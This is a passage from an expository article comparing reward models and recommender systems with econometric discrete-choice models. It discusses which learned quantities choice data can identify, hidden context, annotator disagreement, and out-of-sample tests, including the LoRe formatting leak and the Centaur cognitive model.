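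| Differences between people | Classes with their shares | None | Separate weights per annotator for a few features | Implicit in the user vectors |

A standard error measures how much an estimated weight would typically vary if the analyst repeated the study with a new sample. If the price weight is −0.2 with a standard error of 0.03, the true value plausibly lies between about −0.26 and −0.14, and the analyst can be confident that people dislike higher fares. SARM's weights have no such range, so the gap between +0.000801 for programming and +0.000706 for ethics could be a stable property of human preferences or an accident of the training sample. Such accidents are likely with about 65,000 weights and 80,000 pairs, which is little more than one comparison per weight.

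Movva and colleagues are in a better position because they use an ordinary regression with few features. But they estimate each feature's effect with only length held constant, whereas a logit estimates the weights on price and time together, so that the weight on time describes the effect of a longer journey at the same fare. If well-formatted answers also tend to be more direct, the estimate for each of these features includes some of the other's effect. Movva and colleagues also put the ten strongest features from each of five datasets into a joint regression, and 47 of the 50 remained significant. The features are therefore not just duplicates of each other, although the sizes of their effects may well change when they are estimated together.

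We cannot compute willingness to pay from the features of either the reward models or the Amazon recommender, because neither was trained on prices. Nobody pays for one chatbot answer over another, so comparisons of responses contain no price. Amazon's customers did pay, but the recommender's training data included only who had rated what.

The lists also don't show how weights are distributed across people. SARM applies the same weights to everyone, like any standard Bradley–Terry reward model. In matrix factorisation, each person's weights can be calculated by multiplying the user vectors with the feature directions. Plotting these products for all users would show whether shoppers fall into groups, but Alfasi and colleagues do not report them.

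The features of a reward model may also be harder to change one at a time than the attributes in a model of human choice. A railway can cut ten minutes from a journey without changing the fare, and the weight on time predicts how travellers will respond. It is much less clear how a writer could add one unit of "ethical considerations" to an answer without changing any of the other features. If no possible text could do this, the model still uses the feature's weight to calculate its score, but the weight doesn't describe a trade-off that a person could ever face.

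## What choice data can and cannot determine about a model's interior

A list of one trained model's features and weights is informative about people only if their choices could not have produced a very different list, and often they could have. A model turns its internal quantities into choice probabilities, and different internal quantities can give the same probabilities, just as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 give the same product. Training compares only the probabilities with the recorded choices. Penalties and starting values may determine which internal quantities a model ends up with, but these reflect the engineer's decisions and are not evidence about people.

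More data would not distinguish two such models, because they agree on every choice that anyone could record. Econometricians call a quantity identified if ideal, unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences from sequences of decisions. Both groups face the difficulty that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

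### Constants in the scores

A constant added to every option's score cancels in both the Bradley–Terry formula and the multinomial logit. The constant can differ between prompts, because people compare only responses to the same prompt. A reward model could add 5 to the score of every answer to a cooking question and nothing to answers to legal questions without changing any predicted choice. For a fixed set of items, *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical condition that comparisons determine all the scores up to one shared constant if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. If people compare poems only with poems and computer programs only with programs, the comparisons don't determine the gap between the two groups' scores.

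In a recommender, the same freedom applies to the item vectors. Adding one vector $c$ to all of them changes all of user $n$'s scores by the same amount, $u_n \cdot c$. For example, two items with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (3, 3) to every item vector turns these two into (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a cosine of 0.96, but every user still chooses between the items exactly as before. So if the training objective depends only on differences between scores, similarity between item vectors is weak evidence that people see the items as similar. The monosemanticity score that Alfasi and colleagues used for their fashion features is an average of such similarities.

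### Scale and noise

Choice data determine only the product of the scale $\sigma$ and the weights, which is why analysts set $\sigma$ to 1. The same ambiguity affects comparisons between people. Suppose one traveller has estimated weights of −0.2 on price and −0.1 on time, and another has −0.1 and −0.05. The second traveller's choices are consistent with her caring half as much about both, or with her caring as much as the first but choosing twice as erratically. In either case, both travellers value a minute at 0.5 euros.

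*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies a version of this problem in which each labeller has a trust parameter that multiplies the gap in reward. Trust is negative for a labeller who reliably picks the worse option. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust parameter gives the same probabilities because the two minus signs cancel, so the comparisons alone cannot determine which end of the ranking is better. The method relies on how training starts to find the right direction. If all labellers begin with equal trust, the first step is close to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, and a reliable majority moves the rewards in that direction.

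### Factors that can be mixed

Eldagla and colleagues give the most damaging invariance for anyone who reads features one at a time. In their reward model, each response has a fixed vector $e$, and user $u$'s score for it is

$$r_u = e^{\top} V w_u$$

Here $V$ is a matrix whose columns are factors shared by all users (not the systematic utility), and $w_u$ contains the user's weights on them. Now take any invertible matrix $R$, and replace $V$ by $VR$ and every $w_u$ by $R^{-1}w_u$:

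$$e^{\top}(VR)(R^{-1}w_u) = e^{\top}Vw_u$$

Every user's score for every response stays the same.

The train travellers show what can happen to the factors. Let $e$ contain the fare in euros and the journey time in minutes, and let $V$ be the identity matrix, so that one factor is the fare and the other is the time. Choose

$$R = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

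The first factor is still the fare. The second is now the fare plus the time, and a researcher might name it "overall burden of the journey". Each traveller's new weight on the first factor is her old fare weight minus her old time weight.

| | Original factors | Mixed factors |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | Fare | Fare |
| Factor 2 | Time | Fare plus time |
| Weights of the price-sensitive class | −0.2 and −0.1 | −0.1 and −0.1 |
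| Weights of the price-tolerant class | −0.05 and −0.1 | +0.05 and −0.1 |
| Fast train's lead, price-sensitive class | −1 | −1 |
| Fast train's lead, price-tolerant class | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The fast train costs ten euros more and takes ten minutes less, so the two trains are equal on the mixed second factor. The first factor alone gives −0.1 × 10 = −1 for one class and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for the other. The probabilities of taking the fast train are still 27% and 62%, and the two models give the same probabilities for any other pair of trains.

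No traveller in the second model likes high fares, even though the price-tolerant class has a price weight of +0.05. That weight describes the effect of paying one more euro while the sum of fare and time is held fixed, which also means travelling for one minute less. To a researcher who read it as an ordinary price weight, this class would seem to enjoy paying more, and the model would fail the check for a negative price weight that Mariel and colleagues consider crucial. Treating the two weights as weights on price and time would also value a minute at 1 euro for the price-sensitive class and −2 euros for the price-tolerant one, instead of 0.5 and 2.

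Multiplying the factors by the weights removes the confusion. The product $Vw_u$ is (−0.2, −0.1) for the price-sensitive class and (−0.05, −0.1) for the price-tolerant class in both models. Eldagla and colleagues call this product a reward direction and report only such products. They note that a suitable $R$ can give a single column any cosine with a concept without changing a prediction. When they need separate axes to name, they compute them from the differences among users' reward directions and then rotate them into a simple pattern. The resulting axes do not depend on $R$, though the rule for the final rotation is a convention.

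An engineer can also restrict the weights. LoRe, the earlier method that Eldagla and colleagues build on, requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. This excludes most choices of $R$, but it is an assumption about users, and with a single factor it forces them all to have the same preferences.

In a classic recommender, even the user's direction is uncertain, because training also learns the item vectors and $R$ can transform both the user and item vectors without changing the predictions. Many engineers penalise the squared lengths of these vectors, which rules out stretching the space but not rotating it. A sparse autoencoder can keep the same activations after a rotation, because its directions can rotate with the item vectors. But a stretch changes the reconstruction errors and the lengths of the directions, so two equivalent forms of one recommender can yield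 different features.

A researcher can still find out how a particular network computes its scores by measuring and altering its factors. But she cannot assume that any single factor corresponds to a taste people have, and a second training run on the same choices may well produce different factors.

### Options that rise and fall together

The invariances described so far apply however many options people choose from. Reward models face further limits because they are normally trained on pairs of responses. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that such data encode only the probability of preferring one response to another given the prompt. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model finds the closest approximation to these probabilities that can be produced by giving each response a single score.

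Choices between pairs of options do not show, for example, whether the utilities of different options are correlated. Travellers who mind the fare less than average value all the expensive trains more than average, so differences in preferences produce correlation. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that the utilities of $n$ options follow a joint normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and they fix the constant and the scale by convention. They prove that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ give the same choice probabilities for every pair.

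Suppose two fast trains and one slow train have equal mean utilities and equal variances. Travellers offered any two of them choose each half the time, however the utilities are correlated. When all three are offered, each gets a third of the travellers if the utilities are independent. If the utilities of the two fast trains are almost perfectly correlated, the slow train gets about half and each fast train about a quarter. Only choices among all three trains can distinguish these cases.

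A count of unknowns points the same way. With three options, two means and three numbers for the covariance remain after the constant has gone, and fixing the scale removes one of the five. Three pair probabilities cannot determine four unknowns. Adding best-of-three choices gives the probability of every complete ranking, because

$$P(A > B > C) = P(B > C) - P(B \text{ best of three})$$

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the ranking probabilities determine $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ uniquely. With more options, they combine results from different triples, and the number of triples they need grows roughly as $n^2$ instead of $n^3$.

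Three-way comparisons are also useful without the assumption of a normal distribution. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that annotators belong to hidden types and find that three-way preferences can identify the types but binary comparisons cannot. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models people whose choices mix a deliberate ranking with a second cognitive process. Choices from pairs alone cannot isolate the deliberate ranking, but choices from pairs and triples together identify every parameter. The information comes from how the relative probability of two options changes when a third is added.

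In a logit, adding a third option never changes the odds between the other two, by independence of irrelevant alternatives. A developer who collects three-way choices and fits an ordinary reward score to them therefore learns nothing about correlation between options, because the model has no parameter for it. Recommender data has an advantage because users usually choose from long lists, but only if the log records everything that was on the list.

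### Hidden context and the spread of rewards

A reward model receives the prompt and the responses, but usually not who chose between them or what instructions that person had. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from students, most of whom come from high-income families. One question is whether the chatbot should mention Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students.

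Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of students with high incomes and +10 to the 20% with low incomes. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2. If each student votes for what she prefers, 80% vote against including it, and a Bradley–Terry model gives it a score of $\ln(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.39$ relative to leaving it out. If the information were worth only +2 to low-income students, its average value would fall to −0.4, but the votes and the score would stay the same.

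Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can recover the average utility in general, even from unlimited comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion for anonymous preferences and proposes using information about the annotators to overcome this limit.

In these conditions, a reward model learns something closer to a voting rule. If developers sample pairs uniformly, have unlimited data and place no limits on the score function, the scores rank responses by Borda count, the average probability of beating the other responses. A response's rank can therefore depend on which alternatives the developers included.

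As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a range of utilities for each response. One version predicts a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, and

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The effect of hidden context shows up in

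$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{means})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{means}) + \text{average of } s^2}$$

which is 1 if the text of the responses accounts for all the variation in utility. They tried this on HH-RLHF, where some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The value was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The model had detected the mixture without seeing which instructions applied to which pair.

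Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the predicted spread to score responses. In a second version, which assigns probabilities to a fixed grid of utilities, they took the first percentile of each response's distribution as its score instead of the mean. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, the harmful response then outscored the safe one in 13.4% of cases, down from 32.1%, and accuracy on helpfulness did not change.

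*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows why a predicted spread should not be interpreted by itself. Doubling every $r$ and every $s$ leaves the result of the formula above unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every $r$. A standard deviation of 2 is therefore uninterpretable unless something else fixes the scale. Doubling does not change the $r^2$ measure, because it multiplies all the measure's terms by four. The measure's weakness is that it assumes the utilities of the two responses vary independently. They may be correlated because the same person judges both, and pairwise choices do not reveal that correlation.

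Fang and colleagues fix the scale with anchors, which are labels for single responses that record whether the utility exceeds a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and a higher threshold $\tau_2$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points at which $\Phi$ equals the two shares of positive labels. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of people place a response above the lower threshold and 50% above the higher one. Then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the response's mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

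The proof assumes that utilities are normally distributed and that thresholds mean the same to everyone. It also requires the labels to reflect the same utilities as the comparisons, which is harder to ensure. Most preference datasets lack such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them from other reward models' scores or language-model judges' ratings. The fitted means and spreads therefore depend partly on those models, and interpreting these estimates as facts about people would require labels from the people who made the comparisons.

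### Differences that people overlook

A vote near 50–50 may mean that two responses are about equally good. It may also mean that one is much better and few labellers noticed, for instance because the other contains a subtle error. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log odds of a choice as

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = d + a\Delta$$

$\Delta$ is the difference in value a person would see after careful thought, $a \geq 0$ is the attention she gives it, and $d$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the response on the left.

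If 55% of people choose response A, the log odds are about 0.2. All of these explanations fit:

| Difference in value | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.2 |

In the last row, A is the worse response. Xing proves that for any set of rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly. The result assumes that attention and defaults can vary freely from pair to pair. If attention is constant and there are no defaults, a Bradley–Terry model recovers the rewards up to an additive constant and a scale factor.

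Uneven attention can reverse the ranking of two options even when most people choose the better option in every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C because that difference is easy to see. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their average win rate, as the Borda count does. B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, so the model ranks B first.

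If each option had a single score, the log odds around a circle from A to B to C and back to A would sum to zero, because each score would be added once and subtracted once. Here they sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so single scores can't produce these data. Xing looked for circles with nonzero sums in 15,001 votes comparing 32 chatbots on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). The part of the log odds that single scores can't represent was 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone ($p = 0.008$).

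The discrepancy is real but small, and either uneven attention or pooling different people and prompts could cause it. Passing the test would not prove much either. If labellers favour familiar formats by the same amount in every comparison, the log odds around every circle still sum to zero, and the reward model's estimate of a response's value will include the effect of this habit.

Xing proposes to address this by recording more than the choice. In an experiment by other researchers, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and the experimenters knew how much closer it was. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of this difference. Response times gave some. They averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The participants were judging angles rather than stating preferences, so it is not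 known whether labellers' response times would be as useful.

When shoppers consider only some of the products on sale, econometricians may be unable to tell from their choices whether they rejected a product or never considered it. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, concludes that the analyst must either make assumptions that restrict how people form the set they consider or collect data that reveal it. The same problem arises in a recommender's log. A user who never buys first-class tickets may dislike the price or may never have scrolled down to them, so a "price-sensitive" feature could reflect either.

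### What disagreement means

When labellers split evenly, it is tempting to look inside the reward model for the two camps. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that anonymous votes do not reveal whether there are any camps. They assume that each annotator has a stable tendency on each question and that people without a strict preference toss a fair coin when the form demands an answer. An even split then fits at least three situations:

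| Situation | Two annotators disagree | One annotator contradicts herself | Abstains if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers erratically | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps with firm, opposite views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a strict preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The last two columns contain the remedies, which are to ask some annotators the same question twice and to let people decline to choose. The rate at which different annotators disagree, minus the rate at which annotators contradict themselves, equals half the variance of people's tendencies, which is the measure of lasting disagreement. An option to abstain shows how many people have no strict preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the two additions together separate all three situations, and they confirm this on simulated data.

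Asking a person the same question twice shows how firm her preference is only if her second answer is independent of the first, given her underlying tendency to choose each option. Someone who remembers her first answer and repeats it will seem to have a firm view, so the two askings should probably be far apart in time. Two annotators may also disagree consistently because they understand the instructions differently, rather than because they hold different values.

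### Quantities worth testing

Comparing a model with a structured account makes sense only for quantities that are the same in all equivalent models. This holds even when researchers have planted the preferences and know the true weights. They should compare those weights with the model's reward directions rather than its separate factors, which may be mixtures even after perfect training.

| Internal quantity | Worth testing? | Reason or condition |
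|---|---|---|
| Choice probabilities | Yes | The data determine them directly, for the kinds of choice they contain |
| Differences between scores for the same prompt or user | Yes | The analyst must first fix the size of the noise |
| Ratios of attribute weights, such as willingness to pay | Yes | They must come from changes in the score, and the attributes must vary separately in the data |
| Reward directions, $Vw_u$ | Yes, up to scale | The response vectors must be fixed |
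| Correlations between utilities | With more data | Three-way choices |
| Mean and spread of a response's reward | With more data | Anchors at two thresholds |
| Value as distinct from attention | With more data | Response times or similar records, plus assumptions about attention |
| Lasting disagreement between annotators | With more data | Repeated questions to the same person |
| Level of a raw score | No | Adding a constant changes it |
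| Absolute size of a weight | No | It depends on the size of the noise |
| Single columns of a factor matrix, and their cosines with concepts | No | $R$ can change them at will |
| Single coordinates of a user embedding | No | $R$ can change them at will |

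## Out-of-sample prediction as a test

Choice probabilities are the easiest quantity to test. The researcher holds back some choices, trains the model on the rest, and compares its predictions with what people did. The conclusions she can draw depend heavily on which choices she held back.

### Three prediction tasks

Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Flexibility without foresight*, separate three tasks that a single accuracy figure can easily blur:

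| Task | Train example | Available information about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the estimation data | Explaining the trips from which the analyst estimated the weights | Those same trips |
| Predicting new people | Forecasting the trip of a traveller outside the sample | At most characteristics such as age or income |
| Predicting known people | Forecasting the next trip of a traveller in the sample | Her earlier choices |

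Econometricians mostly predict the choices of new people, while a recommender mostly predicts the choices of users whose past behavior it has logged. A standard reward model can't do the latter, because it handles every annotator as new, even those whose other votes are in its training data. A recommender and a reward model that both reach 70% accuracy have therefore done so on different tasks.

### Seven models of trips and vaccine choices

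Hess and van Cranenburgh compared seven models on each of two datasets. The first contains 11,346 trips by 400 people, recorded by GPS, with between 11 and 50 trips per person. About half the trips were by car and a quarter on foot, and the rest were by bus, rail, taxi or bicycle. In the second, 2,147 people in the UK each made six choices about COVID-19 vaccines, for a total of 12,882. Every question offered two vaccines, each available free after a wait or for a fee, and the option of no vaccination.

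The models were a plain logit, a mixed logit and a latent class logit with three classes, each with and without three facts about the person (sex, being over 60, and earning over £60,000). The latent class logit had two versions with these facts, one where they enter the utilities and one where they enter the class shares. For the vaccines, all the models were built on a nested logit, which lets the four vaccine options be closer substitutes for each other than for refusing.

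Hess and van Cranenburgh estimated the models on 80% of the people, leaving out each person's last choice. They used those last choices to test predictions for people in the estimation data, and the other 20% of people to test predictions for new people. The column headings in their table of sample sizes appear to be swapped, because the table lists 1,718 people for the trip data, which covered only 400 travellers. If so, the estimation data are 8,749 trips by 320 people and 8,590 vaccine choices by 1,718 people.

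The fit on these data, measured by the log-likelihood (the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to what people chose, where closer to zero is better), was:

| Model | Trips | Vaccine choices |
|---|---|---|
| Plain or nested logit | −3,789 | −10,958 |
| The same with personal characteristics | −3,711 | −10,881 |
| Mixed logit | −2,605 | −9,494 |
| The same with personal characteristics | −2,585 | −9,469 |
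| Latent class logit | −3,019 | −9,681 |
| The same with characteristics in the utilities | −2,985 | −9,662 |
| The same with characteristics in the class shares | −3,013 | −9,655 |

The mixed logit's advantage over the plain logit, averaged over the 8,749 trips, is equivalent to raising the typical predicted probability of a recorded trip from 65% to 74%.

The advantage disappeared in prediction, which Hess and van Cranenburgh measured by the average probability a model assigned to the option the person chose. For new travellers, the plain logit did best, the latent class logit came second and the mixed logit came last, reversing the earlier order. The two models without random differences between people also did best for new vaccine respondents.

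For known people, the mixed and latent class logits again did worse than the plain models when predictions didn't use those people's histories. Posterior prediction, which does use them, improved both models substantially on both datasets, and on the trips the mixed logit improved more than the latent class logit. The vaccine data were a hard test because the last question was the same for everyone and had fees and waiting times quite unlike those in the earlier questions.

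### Why a better fit need not give better forecasts

The two-class train example, in which 27% of price-sensitive travellers, 62% of price-tolerant ones and 41% of all travellers take the fast train, shows where the advantage in fit comes from. A logit without classes can also predict 41% if it has a constant for the fast train. Now suppose every traveller faces this choice twice:

| | Two-class model | Model without classes |
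|---|---|---|
| Fast train both times | 19.8% | 16.8% |
| One of each | 42.4% | 48.4% |
| Slow train both times | 37.8% | 34.8% |

The two-class model multiplies the probabilities within each class and then averages over the classes. The model without classes in effect averages first and multiplies afterwards, and the results differ:

$$\sum_c s_c \prod_t P_t(\beta_c) \;\neq\; \prod_t \sum_c s_c P_t(\beta_c)$$

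When a person faces the same choice twice, the probability that they pick a given option both times is 19.8% under the two-class model and 16.8% under the model without classes. The difference is the variance of the choice probability over the population, 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.62 − 0.27)², or about 0.03. People repeat their choices more often than the model without classes predicts, so the two-class model fits their sequences of choices better. For a single choice by a new person, both models predict 41%, because that forecast depends only on the average probability.

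Hess and van Cranenburgh also estimated the mixed and latent class models as though every choice came from a different person. The models then fit barely better than those without random differences, as one would expect if the gain comes from repeated choices by the same person.

This argument explains why the mixed logit's advantage disappears, but not why it should do worse than the plain logit. Some of the reversal may come from the measure of prediction, because the average probability of the chosen option gives overconfident predictions higher scores. If 41% of people take the fast train, a model that correctly predicts 41% scores 0.41² + 0.59² ≈ 0.516, while a model that wrongly predicts 20% scores 0.41 × 0.2 + 0.59 × 0.8 = 0.554. A logarithmic score would rank the two models correctly. Averaging over people with different weights tends to make predictions less extreme, so the measure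 can give a mixed logit a lower score even when its probabilities are right.

The results for market shares are less clear. For the new vaccine respondents, the models without random differences had the largest errors in the overall shares of free, paid and no vaccination, although they did best on the average probability. So there is good reason not to expect a better fit to carry over to new people, but weaker evidence that plain logits forecast better.

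*Modelling preference heterogeneity in stated choice data* (Colombo, Hanley and Louviere, 2008) compared three models of 1,187 choices about the landscape of upland farms in north-west England. The latent class model fitted best, but all three predicted well out of sample. The models implied different values for most of the individual landscape features, so their good predictions did not show which weights were right.

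Similarly, a reward model that correctly represented several camps of annotators might predict held-out votes no better than one that represented only their average, since neither has information about who is voting. Equal accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model fails to represent the camps. The two models' predictions can differ once the options change, as happened in the train example when the extra fare for the fast train doubled.

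### What a person's history adds

Posterior prediction updates the class shares on a person's own choices. Suppose a traveller has three times paid 4 euros to save 5 minutes. A price-sensitive traveller accepts this offer with probability 0.426 and a price-tolerant one with probability 0.574. Her probability of being price-tolerant rises from 0.40 to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.574^3}{0.4 \times 0.574^3 + 0.6 \times 0.426^3} \approx 0.62$$

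The predicted chance that she pays again rises from 0.485 to 0.62 × 0.574 + 0.38 × 0.426, or 0.518.

That is a small gain for three choices. When the offer was ten minutes for ten euros, three fast trips raised the forecast from 41% to 58%, because the two classes respond to that offer very differently. So how much a history improves prediction depends on what the person was choosing between. If users' histories barely improve a recommender's predictions, the users may have similar tastes, or the histories may consist mostly of choices that people with different tastes would make the same way.

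A user embedding also changes after each choice, but in a different way. Imagine a recommender whose item vectors contain the fare and the journey time, so that the user embedding contains the weights on them. A new user starts with the population averages, −0.14 and −0.1, which again give a 0.485 chance of paying 4 euros to save 5 minutes. If she takes the fast train, training moves her embedding by a multiple of the difference between the two item vectors:

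$$u \leftarrow u + \eta\,(1-P)\,(v_{fast} - v_{slow})$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The difference between the vectors is (4, −5), so for every 4 units that the price weight rises, the time weight falls by 5. A penalty on the distance from the average limits how far the embedding moves. We can choose the penalty so that, after three such choices, the embedding gives the same forecast as the posterior:

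| | Posterior prediction | User embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Price weight (posterior mean for the classes) | −0.107 | −0.127 |
| Time weight | −0.100 | −0.116 |
| Chance of paying 4 euros to save 5 minutes | 0.518 | 0.518 |
| Chance of choosing a train ten minutes faster at the same fare | 73% | 76% |

The two classes differ only in their price weights, so posterior prediction does not change the time weight. The embedding instead attributes the traveller's behaviour partly to price and partly to time. Held-out trips similar to her past trips could not distinguish the two models.

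Real recommenders can come closer to the posterior than this. Their item vectors can stretch along the directions in which users differ most, so a given penalty allows more movement there. If a network computes the user's vector from her history, training pushes its predictions towards the true posterior prediction, because that has the lowest possible expected log loss. But the network doesn't have to store anything like a class probability.

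Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, built a model of this kind for psychology experiments. They collected choices from 601 people, each of whom completed tasks from two of four families, and trained a language model with eight billion parameters to predict a person's behaviour in one task from her behaviour in another. They then tested it on people outside the training data in three ways: with the person's own history, with someone else's, and with none. The average negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better, were:

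| Family of tasks | Own history | Another person's | No history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Risk and delay | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Categories and estimates | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| Cooperation and fairness | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

The model predicted best in every family when given the person's own history, so it uses information about individuals. But part of the gain over no history does not depend on whose history it is. A stranger's history provides almost a third of the gain for risk and delay, and three quarters for categories and estimates. A prompt with no history may also look unfamiliar to a model trained on prompts that have one. Comparing the person's own history with a stranger's, instead of with no history, avoids both problems. A recommender's engineers could run the same check by giving the model another user's embedding.

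Asano and colleagues also probed the model's hidden states. They gave it each person's choices in a reward-learning game, along with a description of a card game. A linear probe could then roughly rank people by how much risk they took in the card game, although the model had received none of their card choices. In other cases the probes predicted little, and when predicting social behaviour from a different family of tasks, they did slightly worse than probes on the original language model.

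### When the answer leaks into the test

All these comparisons assume that nothing in the held-out data gives away the answer. Eldagla and colleagues found a leak in the released code of LoRe, the method that gives each annotator her own weights on a shared set of directions. The code stored the preferred response as plain text and the rejected one as a list, so the language model received the rejected response with square brackets, quotation marks and commas around it. A model could identify the preferred response from this punctuation, without any information about what people like.

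LoRe's held-out accuracy was about 0.98 with this formatting error. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, it fell to about 0.59, no better than the pretrained reward model LoRe was built on. Testing on held-out data did not reveal the error because the brackets were in both the training and test pairs.

The leak also made the model's shared directions, which should have described different tastes, all converge on the single direction that encoded the formatting. Anyone inspecting them would have found a direction that separated preferred from rejected responses almost perfectly, and could easily have named it "quality". In a similar error, the code used a column from an unrelated matrix inside the language model as the pretrained model's reward direction.

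The 98% accuracy was itself a reason for suspicion, because people who compare chatbot answers on contested subjects are very unlikely to be that consistent. If every pair had the same gap in score, a logit model would need a gap of 3.9 for people to choose the higher-scoring response 98% of the time, but a gap of only 0.36 for them to do so 59% of the time.

The way a researcher splits the data can also cause leaks, as with the probes that had to be tested on separate questions. In the simulated population that Eldagla and colleagues built, all users judge the same responses, so a model could memorise which responses usually win. They held out whole prompts to prevent this.

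### Centaur and the inference from prediction to process

Psychologists have disputed whether Centaur's accurate predictions, even if no data leaked, show anything about how the model works or how people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) made Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101. This collection of 160 psychology experiments, written out as text, contains about 10.7 million choices by some 60,000 people.

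Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task. Centaur therefore typically assigned a probability of 64% to what a person did, while the cognitive models assigned 57%.

Their best evidence comes from experiments outside the training data. A model that had merely memorised how people behave in particular experiments should do badly there, but Centaur still did well:

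| Change from the training experiments | Centaur | Llama without tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A third option in a two-option game | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Centaur's internal vectors were also better than Llama's at predicting brain activity in people doing one of the tasks. In the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who was not involved, said Centaur was the first model to do all these types of task just as a human subject would.

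Centaur can be useful even if it isn't an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues began with a simple rule: choose the product with more positive ratings, and let the most reliable expert break ties. They looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found people siding with a more reliable expert against the majority. They then replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. The new model fitted about as well as Centaur (71.7 against 72.5, on a measure where lower is better), while the original rule scored 181.7. The new model also has named attributes and a weight that a reader can interpret. Centaur helped the researchers find this structured account, and they did not have to claim that Centaur contained one.

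The comparison with the cognitive models somewhat favored Centaur. Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model one set of parameters for all participants, so it had to treat each person's parameters as average. Centaur received everything the test participant had done so far, which in effect let it make posterior predictions. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists typically fit such models to each individual, so the procedure puts the models at a disadvantage. The results of Hess and van Cranenburgh suggest that this could account for a substantial part of Centaur's lead.

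Namazova and colleagues' main objection is that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than generating humanlike behavior. In one of their tasks, people choose repeatedly between two options, and halfway through the better option becomes the worse one. Suppose someone picks the first option 55 times and then the second 45 times. A rule that predicts she will repeat her last choice is right for 98 of the 99 choices after the first. It misses only the switch, the one choice that shows she has learned, and a simulation that followed the rule would never switch.

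Namazova and colleagues found a milder form of this in Centaur. When it had to continue from its own choices, it switched only weakly on average, and in some runs not at all. Untuned Llama predicted less accurately but switched more like the learning model that had generated the test data. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, left to run by itself, explored much as people do in another task, which was designed to detect whether people explore more when they have more choices left. Namazova and colleagues contradict this, finding that Centaur did not explore more when more choices remained.

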